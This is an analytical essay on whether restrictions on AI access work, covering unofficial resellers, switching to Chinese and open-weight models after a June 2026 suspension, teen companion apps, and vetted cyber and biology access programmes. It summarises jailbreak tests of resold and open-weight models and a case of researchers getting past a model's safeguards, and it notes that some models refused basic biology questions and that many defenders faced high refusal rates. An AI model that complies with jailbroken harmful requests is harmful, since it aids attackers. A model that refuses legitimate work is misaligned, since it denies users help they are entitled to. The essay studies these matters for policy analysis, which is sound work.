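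Demand for ChatGPT is likely to be high in China because scientists there need to publish in English, which they usually learned as a second language, and ChatGPT is very good at polishing English. To account for this, Bao and colleagues compared only Asian countries where English is not an official language. They found no significant difference in use between barred and other countries in the first ten weeks after ChatGPT's release, but over the whole period use was 2.2 percentage points higher in the barred countries. That makes language a less likely explanation for the gap, but other explanations remain possible. For example, Chinese scientists may be under more pressure to publish than scientists in South Korea, or may take up new software faster.

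The first ten weeks may be the most informative, because a trade in workarounds had little time to grow. In biomedical preprints, barred and permitted countries used ChatGPT equally. In a second set, mainly physics, mathematics and computing, use was 2.1 points lower in barred countries, with a 95% interval from about 4.6 points lower to 0.4 points higher. If real, that would be a large reduction, since few scientists anywhere were using ChatGPT yet. So the restrictions may have worked at first and then failed as they became easier to get around. Bao and colleagues describe how quickly sellers in barred countries began to offer ready-made accounts and relay services.

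Scientists are also unlikely to be typical. Bao and colleagues point out that they may be better than other workers at finding workarounds and have more reason to look for them. Someone in a barred country who wanted a chatbot for recipes had much less reason to persist. Scientists may still have gained less than they hoped, since biomedical preprints marked as ChatGPT-assisted got slightly more views but no more citations.

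### What unofficial resellers sell

An unofficial reseller sells access to a restricted model without its maker's permission. It claims to pass customers' requests on to the real model through its own accounts. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) call these services shadow APIs. They audited some of them between September and December 2025.

Among papers from two large AI conferences in 2024, 92 projects had published code that called a commercial model, and 21 of them (23%) used at least one unofficial reseller. A search for the same web addresses elsewhere found 17 resellers and 187 papers that had used them, mostly by authors in places such as China where access is restricted. But not everyone in that 23% was barred from the official service. Some people buy from resellers because official prices are high or because they cannot pay by the accepted methods.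 The same resellers also offer DeepSeek's models, which people in China can use without a reseller.

Zhang and colleagues then tested three of the 17 resellers, chosen partly for their popularity. Each offered eight models, giving 24 combinations to test. To identify the model behind each one, they sent a fixed set of questions and compared the answers with those of known models. In 11 of the 24 cases (46%), the answers matched a different model from the one advertised. When they ran the same method on services they had built themselves, it wrongly flagged 3% of those that used the advertised model, so false alarms should account for about one of the 11 at most.

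Not every mismatch cheated the customer. In six of the 11 cases, the answers looked like those of a weaker model. Two of the three resellers sold "GPT-5" that answered like GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. In four cases, the answers matched a newer or larger model related to the advertised one, and in the last case they matched an older version of the same model. The test may confuse closely related models, so the six cases are more reliable evidence of fraud.

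A customer who is sold a small open-weight model as GPT-5 has unknowingly moved to a substitute, often at full price, rather than regaining access to GPT-5. One reseller charged the official rate for its imitation GPT-5, and another charged 9% more than the official rate for a "GPT-4o-mini" that resembled a small Chinese model. For an older Google model, one reseller charged about seven times the official price. Across the 24 cases, higher prices did not predict better results.

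### Why a reseller can be worse than the official service, or than nothing

Swapped or altered models can give dangerously bad answers to people who trust the advertised model name. On a set of questions from US medical licensing exams, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.8% through the official service and about 37% through all three resellers. The resellers' model passed the identity test, so they may have been running the real model with its reasoning turned down to save money, although Zhang and colleagues could not confirm this. One question concerned a woman in labour with heavy bleeding who asked to move to a hospital better equipped for a high-risk birth. The official model chose the right answer in all three attempts, but the resellers' versions chose the same wrong one every time, so someone relying on them would have been better off giving up on AI and calling a doctor.

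Resellers can also read and keep what their customers write, because every request passes through their computers. Those requests might include an employer's code or the details of an illness. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether any of the services store prompts, and customers cannot tell from the answers. Official providers may keep records too, but they publish privacy policies, and customers know whom to sue. Logs of questions and answers are also useful for distillation, so a reseller could sell them to a rival laboratory.

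Customers of a reseller also have almost nobody to hold to account. Individuals who disclosed no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 services, and only one service had a valid company registration in China. By the time Zhang and colleagues finished writing, four had closed and stranded their customers. The model's maker has a similar problem, because a dangerous request traced to a reseller leads only to an account that may serve thousands of people. The maker cannot warn or ban the person who wrote the request, so it loses the deterrence that comes from attaching a name to every request.

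It is less clear whether a reseller makes deliberate misuse easier. Zhang and colleagues sent harmful requests from two standard test sets, using four published techniques for getting past a model's refusals. Another model scored the answers from 0 (harmless) to 1 (fully harmful). The largest differences they report went in opposite directions for two of the models.

| Model and test set | Official service | Resellers |
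|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, JailbreakBench | 0.02 | 0.04 at one reseller |
| GPT-5-mini, AdvBench | 0.01 | 0.05 at one reseller |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, JailbreakBench | 0.90 | About 0.67 at all three |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, AdvBench | 0.95 | About 0.82 at all three |

GPT-5-mini's scores rose by large ratios but stayed close to zero. The decreases for Gemini were much bigger, perhaps because a model with less reasoning gives worse answers to harmful questions as well as medical ones. On this evidence, the risk ratio could be below one for a misuser who moves to a reseller, because resellers can sell a weak model to a criminal as easily as to anyone else. It is probably above one for ordinary users, because they get worse answers and expose their prompts to strangers.

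### The trade in Claude

The audit did not cover Claude, which Anthropic does not offer in China, but companies there have found other ways to use it. When Anthropic adopted its ownership rule in September 2025, it said that companies from places it does not serve were still getting access, for instance through subsidiaries in other countries. The rule did not end the practice. In July 2026, *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions* (Chang, 2026) described reports that Chinese companies, including TikTok's owner ByteDance and the payments company Ant Group, had used overseas entities, cloud services and VPNs to reach Claude. Anthropic responded by stepping up its efforts to detect them.

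An identity check alone does little to keep out subsidiaries. An engineer at the Singapore office of a Chinese company can show a genuine passport and local address. To enforce its rule, Anthropic has to find out who owns the company, which may be why it now asks organisations for a registration number as well as checking the applicant.

Smaller buyers can go to a reseller. The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* describes an ordinary office building in Haidian, a Beijing district full of universities and technology companies. According to one occupant, six of its roughly 30 tenants sold Chinese customers access to Claude. One person's count in one building is weak evidence of the trade's size, especially in a district where such sellers would be expected. But it suggests that sellers can work from rented offices without much fear of the authorities.

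Document checks should make this trade harder and more expensive, because a reseller who loses an account needs another person's passport to replace it. They also create a new product, verified accounts, which are worth more than unverified ones. Stolen scans like those on Nexus could help criminals produce these accounts.

### What Anthropic's own figures can show

Anthropic estimated that customers who violated its rules brought in 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026). The estimate appeared in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 26 October, which the company had to file before selling shares to the public. Anthropic repeated it in an amended filing a week later. Revenue over those months was $33.2 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers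 It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026), so these customers paid between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion.

That is a lot of money from people who were not supposed to be customers, but only part of it came from people whom access controls had kept out. The estimate covers any breach of Anthropic's usage policies or commercial terms, so it would include both a fraudster in a permitted country and a reseller in Beijing. Anthropic did not give a separate figure for barred regions. The estimate also leaves out anyone Anthropic failed to identify, so revenue from barred customers could be higher or lower than this figure.

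Anthropic told investors that stricter enforcement might slow its growth, though it could not say when or by how much. That risk gives the company a financial reason to search less thoroughly for rule-breakers, but it also faces pressure from the US government and the risk that a rival will copy its models, which are reasons to find them.

Anthropic also says it banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. That is a large number for a service with tens of millions of monthly users, and many of the accounts were probably bulk registrations or repeat attempts by the same people. A high ban count therefore doesn't show whether a gate is working, because it would rise if Anthropic got better at catching people or if those people kept coming back.

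These figures leave out people who gave up. Someone in Tehran or Shanghai who sees that Claude is unavailable and closes the page never opens an account, pays a reseller or breaks a rule. Suppose, for illustration, that barred customers spent $2 billion on Claude in a year. Anthropic's revenue would be the same whether they would have spent $4 billion or $20 billion with open access, but the restrictions would have prevented half of their spending in the first case and nine-tenths in the second.

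Spending is also a poor guide to the number of people, because one large company can spend more than thousands of individuals. The $2 billion could come from a few dozen firms with overseas subsidiaries, while nearly everyone else in the barred countries went without. Anthropic could narrow the range by publishing how many users abandon an identity check, as some pornography sites have done. Even then, it would not know which of them had stopped using the model and which had gone to a reseller.

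## Do barred users switch to other AI models, and are those riskier?

A rival company's model is usually easier to reach than a reseller. Someone who refuses one company's identity check can open another chatbot within a minute, often for free. Whether switching cancels the benefit of the check depends on how many people switch and how risky the other model is compared with the first.

### The June 2026 suspension

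Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Mythos 5 uses the same underlying model but has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. On 12 June, a US order led Anthropic to withdraw both models from everyone (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). The order covered even foreign nationals who live in the United States or work for Anthropic.

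The government acted after Amazon researchers got past Fable's safeguards and had it identify several software vulnerabilities. Anthropic then tested other models and found that many weaker ones could identify the same vulnerabilities, including Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. For this narrow task, people barred by the order could have gotten the same help from other models.

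On the evening of the order, the programmer Simon Willison had a script try Fable about once a minute. Willison (2026) records in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that Fable stopped working at 9:59 p.m. Eastern time, more than four hours after Anthropic received the order. Users then saw an error message with instructions to try Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model that the order did not cover.

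When Fable came back on 1 July, Anthropic had added a filter that sends more coding and security requests to Opus 4.8, and it planned to charge subscribers extra for Fable after an introductory period. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users then found the model blocking basic biology questions.

The suspension was harsher than an identity check because nobody could comply with it or get around it. People could only switch or go without. It was also short, and it took away a product that customers had used for less than four days.

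### Did it push people to Chinese models?

Many commentators expected barred users to switch to other AI models. Gordon (2026) reported this prediction in *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* four days after the order, when analysts were already calling the order a gift to Chinese laboratories. Shen (2026) noted in *Anthropic's AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine* that the Beijing company Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, launched its open-weight model GLM-5.2 one day after Anthropic switched Fable off. A blog post, *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), concluded from usage data that GLM had taken some of Anthropic's share.

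Most of the evidence comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace through which developers send requests to hundreds of models. It measures use in tokens, the short chunks of text that models read and write. Switching is easier there than almost anywhere else, because a developer can change models without opening a new account. If the suspension caused a rush to Chinese models, it should appear in OpenRouter's data.

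Chinese models were gaining share on OpenRouter long before June. US companies had sent them more than 30% of their tokens every week since 8 February, peaking at 46%, according to CNBC figures that Quartz (2026) reported in early July. The share was 4.5% in the first half of 2025. *接近六成，三倍于年初！美企对中国模型使用量激增*, an article from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, reports that Chinese models overtook American ones among these companies in March. On 2 June, the investor Tunguz put open-weight models' share of OpenRouter tokens at 69%, excluding models he couldn't classify as open or closed.

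The same shift was visible outside OpenRouter. Four days before the order, WinBuzzer's *DeepSeek Leads Ramp Trending Software List as Firms Weigh Cheaper AI* (2026) reported that DeepSeek topped the expense-management company Ramp's June list of software vendors that US businesses are buying from for the first time.

Price explains much of this. Gordon reports that DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost $3.48 per million output tokens in June, while Fable cost $50. That month Lindy, a San Francisco start-up that makes AI assistants for email and calendars, moved all its traffic from Anthropic to DeepSeek. "It was just 10x cheaper", its head, Flo Crivello, told NPR (*American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models*, 2026). Lindy had been spending more on Anthropic than on its payroll. A count of start-ups that left Anthropic in June would include Lindy, even though its stated reason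 was cost.

However, users did not always choose the cheaper models. Between May and September 2025, closed models still handled about 80% of OpenRouter's tokens, even though open models reached about 90% of their performance at a fraction of the price. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) attributes the delay in moving to open models partly to switching costs. By July 2026 the four leading US laboratories had only 23% of the traffic, though use of their models was still rising in absolute terms. Much of the growth in Chinese models' use therefore came from new work rather than work moved from American models.

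### The weeks before and after

Song Xinyue, a reporter for the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily, adds up the tokens used on OpenRouter every week, as in *中国AI大模型调用量连续6周领跑* (宋, 2026). The totals below are in trillions of tokens and cover only the models on OpenRouter's most-used list.

| Week | Fable 5 | Chinese models | US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 June | Not yet released | 14.19 | 3.20 |
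| 8–14 June | Available 9–12 June | 18.42 | 5.72 |
| 15–21 June | Suspended | 18.81 | 5.76 |
| 22–28 June | Suspended | 20.39 | 4.25 |
| 29 June–5 July | Returned 1 July | 23.45 | 4.28 |

Use of Chinese models grew by 27% in the week before Fable's release, by 30% in the week of its release and suspension, and by 2% in the first full week without it. If many people who lost Fable had moved to Chinese models, that last week should have been one of the strongest. Instead, use of Opus 4.8 rose by 36%, according to Song. Opus 4.8 was less than a month old, so its use may have been growing anyway, but the rise fits with users following an error message that recommends it.

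The next week, US models' tokens fell 26% and Chinese models' rose 8%, mostly because models entered and left the list. Claude Sonnet 4.6 dropped off, which removed all its tokens from the US total, and GLM-5.2 joined with 2.11 trillion. The other Chinese models on the list together handled slightly fewer tokens than the week before. Chinese models grew by 15% when Fable came back, which is hard to explain if its absence had been driving people to them.

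*Quantitative Analysis* avoids the problem of the list by counting tokens for each company. Anthropic's share of OpenRouter fell from 20.7% in the week of Fable's release to 17.6% in the last full week of June, while GLM's rose to 6.7%. The post wrongly gives GLM's share before the suspension as zero. Its own daily figures show GLM-5.1, the previous version, handling about 63 billion tokens a day in early June, or nearly 2% of the total.

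In the daily figures, GLM's growth started with its new model, GLM-5.2, and not with Fable's suspension. On Monday 15 June, the first working day without Fable, GLM handled 50 billion tokens, fewer than usual. It handled 262 billion on Tuesday, when developers could first send requests to GLM-5.2, and 600 billion on Wednesday, when Zhipu released the model's files.

Much of GLM's growth probably came from other Chinese models. GLM, DeepSeek, Xiaomi, MiniMax and Tencent together held between 66% and 68% of OpenRouter's tokens in each of the four weeks. Anthropic's weekly total fell by 0.32 trillion tokens after the week of Fable's release, while GLM's rose by about 1.7 trillion. Even if every token Anthropic lost had gone to GLM, they would account for less than a fifth of GLM's gain. Anthropic might have grown without the suspension, so its true loss could be larger. If it had kept its 20.7%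 share of the growing market, it would have handled about one trillion more tokens in the last week, nearly three-fifths of GLM's gain. That is close to the most that users leaving Anthropic over the suspension could have added to GLM's growth, and it assumes they all chose GLM.

Fable's usage was also too small to change the totals much. Vercel's AI gateway, which passes developers' requests to many models as OpenRouter does, received 22 Fable requests for every 100 to Opus 4.8 in Fable's first four days, according to Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026). If the ratio was similar on OpenRouter and applied to tokens, Fable would have handled about 0.28 trillion tokens a week. Moving all of them to Chinese models would have raised the Chinese total by 1.5%. Even if a typical Fable request used three times as many tokens as one to Opus, the rise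 would have been below 5%.

### Did businesses lose confidence in US models?

The suspension could have had a wider effect than Fable's size implies. A company that sees the government switch off one American model may worry about the others and move work elsewhere, even work that never used Fable. Paul Triolo, a consultant whom Gordon interviewed, expected companies and governments to explore models from outside the United States for this reason.

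Payment records so far give little support to the idea that users are switching to other AI models. In Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026), 42.4% of businesses paid Anthropic in June, up 1.4 percentage points from May. Only 5.8% of businesses that spent money on AI used the platforms that give access to open-weight and Chinese models, and 93.2% of those businesses also used Anthropic. These figures count customers, not how much they spend, so a firm that moved nine-tenths of its work to DeepSeek would still appear as an Anthropic customer. Anthropic's share of spending on Vercel's gateway fell from 65% in May to 61% in June, which is about where it had been in April.

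The only sign of a larger shift is in card payments through the financial company Slash. Slash's *How Businesses Spent on AI in July 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic received 47.6% of AI spending on its cards in June and 67.9% in July. Nearly all of the July gain came from OpenAI, and the two companies together held about 97.5% in both months. If the suspension sent any of these customers away, most of them went to another American company that also checks identities. But a few large bills can change the Slash figures substantially, and the suspension covered only part of June.

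Businesses did not rush back to Fable either. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* reports that Fable made up only 6% of the tokens businesses bought from Anthropic in the month after its return, and attributes this to the model's price, which is about twice that of OpenAI's flagship. Customers who would not have paid for Fable had no reason to replace it while it was unavailable.

In the week to 22 November, Chinese models led OpenRouter for the 30th week in a row, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). The run began in the spring, about six weeks before the suspension. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* cites an estimate that the Chinese share among US companies reached 63% in the first week of July, far above the earlier peak of 46% in the CNBC data. The gap is unexplained, though the two sources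 may define a US company differently. If they don't, the share jumped in the same week that Fable came back.

### What a proper test would need

A better test would follow individual accounts. It would match each account that used Fable between 9 and 12 June with one that used Opus 4.8 just as heavily but never tried Fable. A difference-in-differences comparison of the two groups' use of Chinese models would estimate the effect of the suspension. The launch of GLM-5.2 reached both groups, so the comparison would remove most of its influence. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to restrict its new GPT-5.6 to approved partners, which may have sent some people looking for alternatives at the same time. The comparison would remove most of that influence too.

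The matching would have to control for how eagerly each account tries new models. People who used Fable in its first four days probably try most new models early, and many would have tested GLM-5.2 whatever happened to Fable.

The records needed to study switching exist. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) uses OpenRouter data on 6.9 million first uses of closed models and 11.5 million first uses of open-weight ones. Twelve weeks later, 5.4% of the accounts that tried a closed model were still using it, as were 4.8% of those that tried an open-weight one. Because most people who try a new model soon drop it, GLM-5.2's usage in its first two weeks is weak evidence of lasting substitution. A researcher would need to wait about three months before counting anyone as having switched.

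Even this test would miss people who use Claude through its own app, because they never appear on OpenRouter. To switch, they have to open a new account and leave their saved conversations behind, so they probably switch less readily than developers do.

### Teenagers and Character.AI

From 25 November 2025, Character.AI, an app for talking with fictional characters, barred under-18s from open-ended conversations, its main feature, after parents had sued over their children's suicide or self-harm. In the weeks before, it limited teenagers to two hours of chat a day and then lowered the limit. They could still use the app to make videos and stories. Character.AI estimates users' ages from their behaviour and, when unsure, uses outside checks, including Persona's.

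Character.AI said under-18s made up less than a tenth of its roughly 20 million monthly users, so the rule affected up to two million declared teenagers and an unknown number who had given a false age. Nobody seems to have published data on where they went. Download counts for rival apps would not settle the question, because companion apps were already growing and the counts don't show who is under 18. A panel like the one that tracked pornography use could, if it included teenagers, show whether those who lost access to Character.AI spent more time on other companion apps.

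Teenagers barred from a companion app may switch to rivals more than teenagers did under Australia's social media ban, because their friends don't have to follow and many rivals ask only for a date of birth. But they cannot take a favourite character and their history with it to a new app, so companion apps are poorer substitutes for one another than pornography sites are.

Independent tests suggest that Character.AI's nearest rivals were about as bad. In 2025 the American charity Common Sense Media and researchers at Stanford posed as teenagers to test Character.AI, Nomi and Replika. All three apps produced sexual role-play and dangerous advice, and the charity advised against companion apps for anyone under 18. A teenager who left Character.AI for Replika would probably have faced about the same risk. Character.AI has added safeguards since then.

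General assistants handled teenagers' crises better than companion apps in a study that Ryan Brewster and colleagues published in JAMA Network Open in 2025. The researchers tested 25 popular chatbots by posing as teenagers in crisis, for example over suicidal thoughts or a sexual assault. Companion apps responded appropriately about one time in five, and general assistants more than four times in five. A teenager in crisis would therefore be at least four times as likely to get a bad response from a companion app as from a general assistant, so switching to a companion app would raise the risk and switching away from one would lower it.

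The effect of Character.AI's rule therefore depends on which kind of product its former users switched to. A similar rule at a general assistant would be more dangerous, because the users it turned away could easily end up on a companion app.

### How much more do open-weight models help with harmful requests?

For adults, the usual worry is that open-weight models will comply with requests that commercial models refuse. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested this in September 2025 by sending several models overtly malicious requests, using a common technique for getting past refusals. DeepSeek's R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models it tried, complied with 94% of them, about 12 times the 8% rate of the American reference models.

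CAISI's ratio applies only to people who make malicious requests and know a technique for getting a model to answer them. CAISI measured whether a model answered, not whether the answer led to harm, and a criminal may get less from a weak model that always complies than from a strong one that occasionally does. DeepSeek has also since replaced the model CAISI tested.

Open weights alone do not explain the gap. OpenAI released an open-weight model, gpt-oss, in August 2025 and found it about as resistant to such techniques as its commercial o4-mini. Anyone who downloads gpt-oss can retrain it to refuse less, but a casual user who runs it as released gets a model that refuses much like a commercial one.

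Commercial models also differ greatly in how strictly they refuse harmful requests. In the reseller audit by Zhang and colleagues, the official version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was far more compliant than that of OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. A misuser who refused OpenAI's identity check could have switched to Gemini without turning to an open-weight or Chinese model, while someone who moved from Gemini to GPT-5-mini would have met much stricter refusals. Both models are now old, but the comparison shows why the risk ratio has to be calculated for a particular switch and not for a whole category of alternatives.

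In June, Anthropic recommended its own Opus 4.8 as the substitute, which is covered by the company's account bans and monitoring. For people who took that advice, the substitute was probably about as risky as the model they could no longer use. When a company restricts access only to its top model, its other models are the easiest ones to switch to.

### What a person loses by leaving an account behind

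Some safeguards are built into the model, and others are part of the service that runs it. A model trained to suggest a helpline when someone mentions suicide will still do so offline on a home computer, but a downloaded model lacks the service's protections. Fable, for instance, has separate, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block dangerous requests, and Anthropic analyses patterns of use afterwards to catch misuse that got through.

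Bans also depend on accounts, so they cannot be enforced on a private copy of GLM-5.2. Since September 2025, OpenAI has let parents link their account to a teenager's, set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, and receive an alert if the company detects signs of acute distress. These parental controls don't apply if the teenager switches to another app.

Most of the switching to open-weight models in June did not involve private copies, though. Developers on OpenRouter and Vercel have accounts and pay bills, so those companies can still cut them off. The companies know less about the people who use the developers' products. When Lindy moved its assistants to DeepSeek, its customers switched without choosing to, and any safeguards they now have depend on Lindy.

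Switching can also reduce some risks. People who run a model at home gain privacy because no company monitors their prompts or keeps their identity documents on file. Using a Chinese company's own service does mean sending it prompts, and Quartz notes that developers worry about data security and Z.ai's relationship with Beijing. Businesses can avoid sending their data to the company by running the model themselves or going through an intermediary, according to Quartz.

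### An estimate for ordinary users

These results can give a rough overall risk ratio for adults who leave a gated assistant. Let s be the share of harm on the gated service that comes from deliberate misuse, with the rest coming from ordinary problems such as bad advice. If the alternative multiplies the first kind of harm by Rm and the second by Ro, then:

risk ratio = s × Rm + (1 − s) × Ro

The table sets Rm at 12, from the CAISI test, and Ro at 1, which assumes that the alternative gives ordinary users equally good advice.

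| Share of harm from misuse (s) | Risk ratio |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 |
| 5% | 1.6 |
| 10% | 2.1 |
| 50% | 6.5 |

If a service's users rarely attempt serious misuse, a ratio between 1 and 2 is a fair guess for those who switch to an open-weight model like the one CAISI tested. The average for everyone who leaves should be lower, because many go to another large American company. If four in five did that and had a ratio of 1, and the rest had a ratio of 2.1, the average would be about 1.2.

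The estimate could be too low for two reasons. People who refuse an identity check may include a higher share of misusers than the gated service had on average, which would raise s among those who leave. Ro is also a guess, and if losing alerts, bans and better advice made ordinary use 50% more harmful, the 10% row would rise from 2.1 to about 2.6.

For teenagers the range is wider, from about a quarter, for those who leave a companion app for a general assistant, to four or more, for those who do the reverse. Both figures come from simulated emergencies, and emergencies are a small part of teenagers' chatbot use. Neither figure includes the harm of spending hours a day with an app that acts like a devoted friend.

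## Does a gate work better when it guards cyber or biological capabilities?

The pornography studies track ordinary visitors who move between near-identical sites. A gate on hacking or biology capabilities is aimed at a few determined people, and the models they can switch to may be weaker than the one they lose access to.

For someone bent on harm, the risk ratio depends on how often each model answers and how useful its answers are:

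risk ratio = (share of harmful requests the alternative answers × usefulness of its answers) ÷ (the same product for the gated model)

In the CAISI test, DeepSeek's model answered malicious requests about 12 times as often as the American models, so attackers who switch to it do less harm only if its answers are less than a twelfth as useful. An identity gate therefore adds little protection to a model that already refuses nearly every harmful request, and it could increase harm by sending attackers to a model that refuses less.

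The result is different for a model that refuses very little. Security professionals and biologists need such models because much of their legitimate work resembles an attack. When such a model is gated, the ratio depends on how capable the alternative is, and it stays below one as long as the alternative is weaker. OpenAI and Anthropic have put their strictest gates on models of this kind.

### Who gets in, and what they can then do

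Much security work involves exploits, which are code that takes advantage of flaws in software. A criminal may ask a model for an exploit in the same words as a penetration tester, whom companies pay to break into their systems and report the weak points. Under vetted access, the AI company therefore checks the person as well as the request.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic did not release the model to the public. According to its *Project Glasswing* (2026), it at first gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. By June, more than 200 companies and governments had access, according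 to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

Since 6 October, anyone who works in security has been able to apply for looser filters on Anthropic's newest Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers.

| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | Approved users | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
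| Defense Access | Responding to break-ins, analysing malware, confirming reported flaws | Individuals and organisations | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, though reviews are running late |
| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

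Applicants pass Anthropic's usual identity or business check and describe their work. Organisations also confirm that they use certain account protections. For Red Team Access, a testing firm must also offer evidence of its record, such as an industry accreditation or a recent credit in the public catalogue of software flaws. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government. It normally logs members' activity to look for misuse, and it forbids some activities in every tier, including extortion and attacks that destroy data on a large scale.

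OpenAI's Daybreak programme was originally called Trusted Access for Cyber. OpenAI says individual applicants must be 18 or over, have a paid plan, register a physical security key and pass an identity check. Biometric Update reports that Persona runs the check, which covers a government ID, know-your-customer (KYC) screening and signals such as the state of the applicant's device. Individuals can apply only for the lower tier, Daybreak Blue. The higher tier, Daybreak Red, gives organisations access to models OpenAI built for security work, though the newest, GPT-6 Cyber, requires further approval.

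Daybreak Blue does not loosen the filters on OpenAI's strongest general models for most members. According to OpenAI's published permissions table, Blue members get fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna but the same treatment as other customers on GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that, given suitable tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and exploit them without a person directing each step.

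An independent researcher with a passport can therefore get a Mythos model with looser filters for defensive work from Anthropic, but OpenAI loosens filters for that researcher only on its less capable models. Anyone who finds OpenAI's rule too strict can apply to Anthropic the same day.

### Biology gates vet the institution

Organisations can apply to OpenAI for fewer refusals on biology in its general models. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires proof of the applicant's identity, workplace and authority to apply on the institution's behalf, and the research must fit the institution's mission. Applicants also answer questions about insider risk, covering channels for reporting misconduct, periodic reviews of who has access, and a named person who watches for misuse. The organisation must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse.

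A stronger family of models, GPT-Rosalind, has two tiers of its own. *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes a Discovery tier that uses an older model, under stricter monitoring, for everyday tasks such as analysing data and planning experiments. The Research tier opens the newest model to a limited set of organisations. Laboratories at US universities get access separately through the scientist who leads the lab, and one lab's approval does not extend to the rest of its university.

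Anthropic at first relied on filters alone. When it launched Fable 5 in June, it blocked almost all biology requests and sent them to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a narrower filter cut these diversions by about 85% in August. So Anthropic now considers most of the requests it first diverted, such as questions about lab results, safe enough to answer. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model. Anthropic has since opened a Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives professionals looser biology filters on its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models.

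Anthropic was this cautious because it believed Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon help they could not find anywhere else. If so, the risk ratio for that help is close to zero, because an attacker stopped by the gate cannot get it elsewhere. A gate works best in this situation, but only until another model can give the same help without one.

### Why let defenders in first?

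The argument is that attackers and defenders look for the same flaws. If a defender finds a flaw first, the software's maker can fix it, and attackers can no longer use it on any machine that installs the fix. If an attacker finds it first, they may break in before anyone else knows it exists. Powerful models will spread sooner or later, so a developer that opens one to defenders first gives them a temporary lead in which to make lasting repairs. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) calls this lead "a window of time".

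The idea predates Mythos. In *Asymmetry by Design*, Ee, Covino and colleagues (2025) at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a Washington think tank, proposed "differential access", in which a developer promotes wide access to a capability, manages access to it, or denies it by default. They argued that even the strictest approach should leave room for some defenders. Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, makes a related point about "adaptation buffers", the time between a dangerous capability's first appearance at a leading laboratory and its wide availability. She doubts that anyone can stop the spread, and would rather use the delay to prepare.

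Under this argument, a gate can be worthwhile even if it fails after six months, provided that defenders fix enough in the meantime. The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that they can. The Cloud Security Alliance, the SANS Institute and OWASP, three bodies that set guidance for security professionals, concluded that organisations are "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term because attackers with AI will find and exploit flaws faster than defenders can patch them. CyberScoop, which reported their conclusion, also noted that Claude Security, an Anthropic product that ran on a public model at the time, had been used to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. That is about 100 a day, which is useful but small compared with the thousands of serious flaws that Mythos Preview found within weeks. In April, Anthropic wrote that defending the world's computer systems "might take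 years", while AI would advance substantially within months.

A head start helps defenders less in biology than in cybersecurity. A software company can send a fix to millions of machines overnight, but a vaccine takes months to develop at best and protects against one disease or a few related ones. So a biology gate has to keep working for much longer to be as useful.

### Defenders who cannot get in

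The most common objection is that vetted access favours large, well-connected organisations. Axios reported in June that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, and described the two companies as kingmakers of the security industry. Price is also a barrier. Once free credits ran out, Mythos Preview cost participants $125 per million output tokens, two and a half times what Fable cost in June.

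OpenAI took a broader approach from the start. In April, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted its several levels of verification with Anthropic's list of about 40 organisations. Even so, by August many defenders faced high refusal rates from the leading models' filters, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

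Anthropic's October rules are much more open, but they still suit established firms best. A small testing company without an accreditation or a credited discovery can qualify for Red Team Access if it has been registered for at least a year, employs two certified testers, publishes information about its services and can document a recent job. A newer firm without either has to wait, even if its staff are skilled. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) also listed reasons for turning organisations away, including the legal environment an organisation works in, the risk that someone could force it to hand over access, and whether it mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers. A competent security firm may therefore be rejected because of conditions in its country that it cannot change.

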